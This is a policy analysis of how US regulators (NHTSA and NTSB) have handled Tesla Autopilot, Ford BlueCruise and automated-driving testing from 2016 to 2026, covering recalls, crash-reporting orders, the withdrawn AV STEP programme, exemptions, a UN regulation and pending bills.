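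NHTSA had investigated Autopilot once, after the Williston crash, from June 2016 to January 2017. It examined the automatic braking, Autopilot's interaction with drivers, other crashes and Tesla's later changes, and it found no defect and no case in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. None of the dozen or so manufacturers it surveyed had designed automatic brakes to deal with crossing traffic. The NTSB objected that NHTSA had not thoroughly examined how far drivers misused Autopilot, what would happen if they kept using it outside its operational design domain, or whether the driver monitoring kept them engaged. This criticism seems fair, because finding that the car performed as designed does little to answer a complaint that the design invites misuse.

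NHTSA's strongest argument for waiting is that a premature rule could delay technology that saves lives. That argument is also less persuasive at Level 2. The 2026 NTSB report cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features. The study covered only older BMW and Nissan cars, so its findings may not apply to newer systems.

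### The Autopilot recall

In August 2021, six months after the NTSB's letter, NHTSA opened a new defect investigation of Autopilot. The investigation began with 11 crashes in which Teslas drove into scenes where emergency crews were working. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, although it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added alerts and other controls to keep drivers attentive.

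NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role, and concluded that Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak for a system that people could use so freely. At the same time, it opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Some cars had crashed after the update, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

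NHTSA's conclusion in 2024 was very close to the NTSB's in 2017. The recall shows that NHTSA can use its authority over defects to address driver monitoring as well as broken parts, and that millions of cars can be changed quickly once a manufacturer agrees. But the remedy came more than seven years after the Williston crash and covered only one company, and NHTSA doubted that it was enough.

Tesla also recalled about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving in February 2023 because the software could cause them to break traffic laws at junctions. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into the software, covering 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

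A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 may raise a different problem. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports, as preliminary information, that a driver using Full Self-Driving overrode it by pressing the accelerator fully, and that the car hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing someone inside. The NTSB had not determined the cause at the time of publication, and NHTSA had opened its own inquiry.

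### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise already had the kind of safeguards the NTSB had asked other manufacturers for. It monitored the driver with a camera and allowed hands-free driving only on roads Ford had approved. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people.

In the 30 seconds before the San Antonio crash on 24 February, the driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 seconds and received two warnings. He was looking at the car's central screen, and in the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second. He could hardly have recognised a stopped car in that time, but each glance reset the timer for the next alert.

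In Philadelphia on 3 March, the driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at about 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone. She was probably also using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested a phone in that position in a similar Ford, the camera system recorded a person staring at it as looking through the windscreen. Better monitoring might have detected the phone use, but the driver would still have been impaired by alcohol. The Board also faulted Ford for letting the car travel that fast under automation.

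Ford stressed that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. But a monitor can work as its maker intended and still fail to detect a distracted driver, which is a reason to have a standard as well as the power to order recalls. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending when the Board met in March 2026, David Shepardson of Reuters reported.

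The crashes also suggest what a standard might measure. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-rating programme, expects a top-rated car to warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would probably have exceeded the ten-second limit. Because this test uses instruments and a clock, it should come much closer to meeting the legal requirement for objectivity than a test of good driving judgement would. It is less certain that more warnings would have changed what he did, since he had looked away again after the first.

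### Where the recommendations stand

The table combines the March 2026 BlueCruise report with the list on the NTSB's page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, last updated on 21 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-38 | NHTSA to verify safeguards that confine Level 2 systems to their ODD | Open; NHTSA's response rated unacceptable in the 2021 letter |
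| H-20-2 | NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot for defects | Open, acceptable response |
| H-20-3 | NHTSA to develop driver monitoring standards with SAE | Closed in March 2026, replaced by H-26-4 |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA to require monitoring that meets those standards | Closed in March 2026, replaced by H-26-4 |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone, and alerts promptly | Open |
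| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds | Open |

The Board closed H-20-3 and H-20-4 fairly favorably because NHTSA had continued its research. NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that SAE had shown little interest in joint standards but that it had the expertise to write them alone. NHTSA presented early results that November. Board member Thomas Chapman was less patient and accused the agency of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, according to an earlier version of Shepardson's story.

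The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024, and extended the requirement to all new vehicles in July 2026. As of the NTSB's March 2026 report, the United States had no federal standard for driver monitoring, and NHTSA had made no regulatory progress towards one. Given how long its rules take, the agency is very unlikely to have a standard in place by the end of 2026.

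## What became of the rulemaking, 2021 to 2026

The NTSB sent its letter on the original deadline for comments, although NHTSA had just extended the deadline by 60 days at the request of the law firm Venable. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety; Extension of Comment Period* (2021) set the new deadline at 1 April. Later commenters disagreed sharply on whether safety assessments should be mandatory.

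The Center for Auto Safety (2021), a consumer group, wanted stricter requirements than the NTSB did. In October 2018, a year before the Board made its Tempe recommendations, the Center had petitioned NHTSA to make every company testing on public roads submit safety information. It now also proposed "gated certification", in which a developer would pass through stages that each allowed a wider ODD. NHTSA would require companies to submit their safety cases, independent reviewers would check them, and each approval would expire after a limited time.

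The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted self-assessments to stay voluntary and thought new FMVSS appropriate only if someone demonstrated a safety need. However, it proposed a pilot programme that would give companies another route onto the road, under NHTSA's oversight, in exchange for sharing data. In its *Comments on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Framework*, the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, also called voluntary approaches more realistic in the near term and suggested that NHTSA learn about the technology from companies applying for exemptions.

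Both ideas depend on a company wanting something from NHTSA, and a company that converts ordinary cars, as Uber did, usually needs no exemption. The Center's scheme would have covered such a company, but its reviewers would have had to judge safety cases before any federal standard existed. The Center thought they could use existing industry standards in the meantime. The Reason Foundation considered the three standards NHTSA had discussed insufficient as a basis for FMVSS. Both may be right, since reviewers can use a standard to decide what to ask even if it is too loose to serve as law.

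### No proposed rule

NHTSA appears never to have turned the 2020 notice into a proposed rule or announced its withdrawal, so the notice's formal status is unclear. In April 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) was still urging the agency to "advance and finalize" the framework. When NHTSA reviewed its recent work on automation in July 2026, it did not mention the notice. An advance notice binds nobody, so the agency could leave it alone.

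It did take up parts of the subject separately, beginning with crash reports.

### Compulsory crash reports

In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system soon after learning of them. Before that, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency heard about such crashes haphazardly, from the media, the police or companies that volunteered the information. The order partly meets recommendation H-17-40, in which the NTSB, after the Williston crash, asked for a standard format for data on automation and a requirement that manufacturers report incidents.

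In April 2025 NHTSA reduced the order's reporting requirements, effective that June. Companies no longer had to file a monthly report when they had no crashes, two companies no longer had to report the same crash, and some kinds of crash that NHTSA had rarely followed up no longer had to be reported at all. Most crashes that had been reportable remained so. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Without the miles driven, these counts can't be used to tell which kind of automation is safer, or whether either is safer than a human driver.

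Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies about the reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. In May 2026, for example, it opened an investigation of the developer Avride after crashes in Texas. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, says that the agency had looked at video footage and at Avride's own reports under the order. The agency was concerned about how the system changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking its lane.

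The order gave NHTSA information it had lacked in 2020, but a company has nothing to report until a crash happens. NHTSA acknowledged this in its January 2025 proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, where it called crash reporting and the investigations that follow "principally reactive". It also wrote that the public had little information on basic facts such as how many ADS-equipped vehicles were on the road and where they operated, a gap that the voluntary AV TEST website had evidently not filled.

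### AV STEP

NHTSA came closest to the review the NTSB had asked for with its January 2025 proposal, known as AV STEP. A company would apply with details of its vehicles and operations and an independent expert assessment of its safety case. NHTSA would examine the application and set terms. Participants would then report regularly and after particular events, and NHTSA would publish much of this material. The programme had one level for vehicles with trained staff ready to intervene and another for vehicles without them, so it could have covered an operation like Uber's in Tempe.

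In 2020 NHTSA told the NTSB that it knew of no consensus on how to evaluate self-assessments. In 2025 it still thought that "the data, methods, and metrics" for a performance standard did not exist, and that no available method could establish conclusively that an ADS was safe. But it now believed it could usefully examine how rigorous a company's engineering was, how well the company understood its system's limits, and whether it had the people and resources to manage the risks. NHTSA called what it would assess "holistic safety", close to the "holistic assessment" the NTSB had wanted. NHTSA's earlier objection to H-19-48 therefore looks much weaker. To avoid misleading the public, the agency said that acceptance into the programme would not be an assurance of safety.

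Participation, however, was voluntary. A developer whose cars met the existing FMVSS could stay out and carry on as before.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, thought the programme asked too much. It warned that burdensome terms would discourage companies from joining and so leave NHTSA with less data, and it suggested lighter requirements for Level 3 systems. The Alliance had proposed a pilot programme itself in 2021, partly under the same exemption power that AV STEP would have used, so it seems to have objected mainly to the terms. The National Safety Council, by contrast, wanted the programme to become mandatory and argued that "unproven" technology should not operate on public roads where conditions are unpredictable, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That goes further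 than the NTSB, which accepted road testing as long as developers had proper safeguards.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, citing the comments, its own reassessment and its progress on other initiatives. It had wanted to oversee a substantial share of ADS operations but concluded from the industry's comments that few companies would take part. It also noted the safety groups' view that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough. Commenters had also disagreed about how the programme should fit with state rules and about using independent assessors.

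The forecast of low participation is believable, though it came from companies that would benefit from easier terms. NHTSA also weakened the incentive to join in April 2025, a month after comments closed, when it gave developers of American-built vehicles a way to get research exemptions without meeting AV STEP's requirements.

A compulsory programme would have satisfied the safety groups and ensured that companies took part. It would also have been a large legal step, since NHTSA does not normally approve vehicles in advance. The agency might instead have required the reports without the admission process. It was already compelling companies to report crashes, but it had issued that order as an enforcement tool, and requiring every company to submit a safety plan might have taken a formal rule.

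### The 2025 framework and its exemptions

NHTSA's current policy dates from 24 April 2025, when the Department of Transportation announced an "AV Framework". The framework aims to prioritise the safety of vehicles already operating, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. Much of the work since then has concerned exemptions for vehicles that do not meet every FMVSS.

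NHTSA grants two main kinds of exemption. Special exemptions cover research, demonstrations and similar uses. Until 2025 NHTSA gave them only to imported vehicles, including more than 460 with an ADS between 2016 and 2025. General exemptions allow a company to sell vehicles or charge for rides, but NHTSA must first invite public comment and find that the exemption serves the public interest.

NHTSA changed how it handles general exemptions in June 2025. It had previously tried to write one set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which worked badly for software that keeps changing. Now a company receives an initial authorisation suited to what its system can currently do, perhaps limited to low speeds in a small area, and NHTSA can widen or otherwise change the terms later. The Center for Auto Safety had proposed something similar in 2021, but it wanted independent reviewers to check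 each stage and the process to apply to every ADS.

For the vehicles they cover, exemptions come fairly close to what the NTSB wanted. A company has to apply before it operates, and NHTSA reviews the application and can attach conditions. But NHTSA is reducing the number of vehicles that will need an exemption. In the first half of 2026 it proposed to excuse vehicles without manual controls from requirements for gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and brake pedals. Sidley reported that the July agenda added plans to revise standards on rear visibility, stability control and sun visors.

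Each of these changes is reasonable by itself, since a gear display serves little purpose in a car that nobody drives. The changes do not relax the required stopping distances. They also do not address whether the software brakes when it should, which NHTSA called "an independent question" in its brake proposal.

Together, though, they could reduce NHTSA's leverage. Zoox, which makes a robotaxi with no manual controls, applied in September 2025 for a general exemption from parts of eight standards. More than a hundred people and organisations commented, and Covington reported in June 2026 that NHTSA had not yet decided. If the standards stop assuming a human driver, a company in Zoox's position may not need to apply for an exemption. NHTSA would then lose the chance to review the company's system in advance, unless a standard for the ADS itself was ready by then.

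### Another attempt at performance standards

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for ADSs, which it expects to lead to one or more FMVSS. The Department of Transportation's agenda of 7 July listed the work at the pre-rule stage. According to the agenda, NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess the safety of ADS-equipped vehicles.

The new work covers much the same subject as NHTSA's 2020 request for comment on a framework to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of ADS performance. It continues the earlier effort in substance, but neither the agenda item, as Sidley quotes it, nor NHTSA's July notice links the two, and there is no sign that they are formally the same rulemaking.

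In 2020 NHTSA was asking whether it needed to regulate at all, but it now expects to identify "behavioral competencies", the things an ADS must be able to do, and to find an objective and repeatable test for each. It also plans to look for metrics that predict and track safety outcomes, which would address its earlier worry that a system might pass a test without being safe in traffic.

NHTSA had written 14 months before the March announcement that the metrics for such standards did not exist, and starting a rulemaking does not create them. Sidley doubted that NHTSA would finish under the current administration, and the time the agency took on its antilock brake rule for trucks suggests the same. If NHTSA published an advance notice at the end of 2026 and then moved as fast as it did on the brake rule, it would issue the final rule in late 2029.

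### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a Global Technical Regulation for ADSs, which may give NHTSA a text to work from. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour. A UN working party had spent about five years on the draft.

NHTSA summarised that draft when describing its own consultation in January 2026. The draft would require a manufacturer to develop its ADS under a safety management system (an organised way of identifying and controlling risks across the company) and to submit a valid safety case. It also covered driving performance, interaction with users, the manufacturer's testing and the monitoring of vehicles after deployment. Some of these provisions correspond closely to the NTSB's criticisms of Uber's safety management after the Tempe crash.

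The US vote did not make the regulation law in the United States. According to Covington, NHTSA still has to start its own rulemaking, and it is uncertain how much of the regulation's substance a US rule would include. NHTSA welcomed the adoption but gave no specific plans.

The safety case may be the hardest part to write into an FMVSS. Under *Chrysler*, compliance with an FMVSS cannot depend on anyone's opinion, and judging whether a safety case is convincing is largely a matter of opinion. NHTSA could more easily require a manufacturer to have a safety case and submit it than make its quality a condition of compliance. That would still give NHTSA more than it gets from the voluntary self-assessments.

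### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of these legal questions, and several bills were pending by late June 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specific to automated vehicles and let developers remove manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give NHTSA one year to decide each exemption request and require it to review the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards every four years.

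The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in late May, would set federal safety requirements, including incident reporting, for automated trucks and other automated commercial vehicles. It would require a human operator aboard automated school buses and automated vehicles carrying hazardous materials, and would allow the federal truck safety agency to override certain state rules. The industry largely supported the bill. But it gives NHTSA no similar duty for cars, so it would not by itself bring about the assessments the NTSB wanted from companies testing automated cars.

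### The NTSB's two recommendations on testing

The NTSB's recommendations that self-assessments be compulsory (H-19-47) and that NHTSA evaluate them (H-19-48) both appear to remain open. NHTSA lists them as open, although its list may be out of date. The NTSB's page on its automation investigations does not mark either as closed, though it does mark several others, including one about Uber's safety management that the Board closed in 2024. The Board still describes the self-assessments as having "a very limited benefit".

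The table sets the later measures against the three things the NTSB asked for.

| Measure | Compulsory? | Before road testing? | Does NHTSA evaluate safety plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Yes, for named companies | No, only after a crash | No, it reviews crash reports |
| AV STEP (withdrawn) | No | Possible, but companies could test without joining | Yes, with an independent assessment |
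| Exemptions | Only for vehicles that need one | Yes, for those vehicles | Yes, for those vehicles |
| Planned ADS standards | Yes, if NHTSA adopts them | Not for every company | Undecided |
| UN regulation | Not in the United States without a new rule | Depends on that rule | Depends on that rule |

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in March 2026 that the agency would soon issue new safety guidance to reflect developments since 2017. The guidance might persuade companies to publish better self-assessments, but it cannot require them to publish any.

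Even a binding ADS standard could leave some test vehicles exempt. A 2015 law allows manufacturers that were already selling certified vehicles in the United States by December of that year to test non-compliant vehicles on public roads, provided they do not sell them afterwards. NHTSA noted in 2025 that some had used this provision for ADS prototypes. Unless Congress changed the law, those companies could keep testing prototypes that did not meet the new standard. A requirement like H-19-47 would still be useful after the standard took effect because it would apply to the testing itself.
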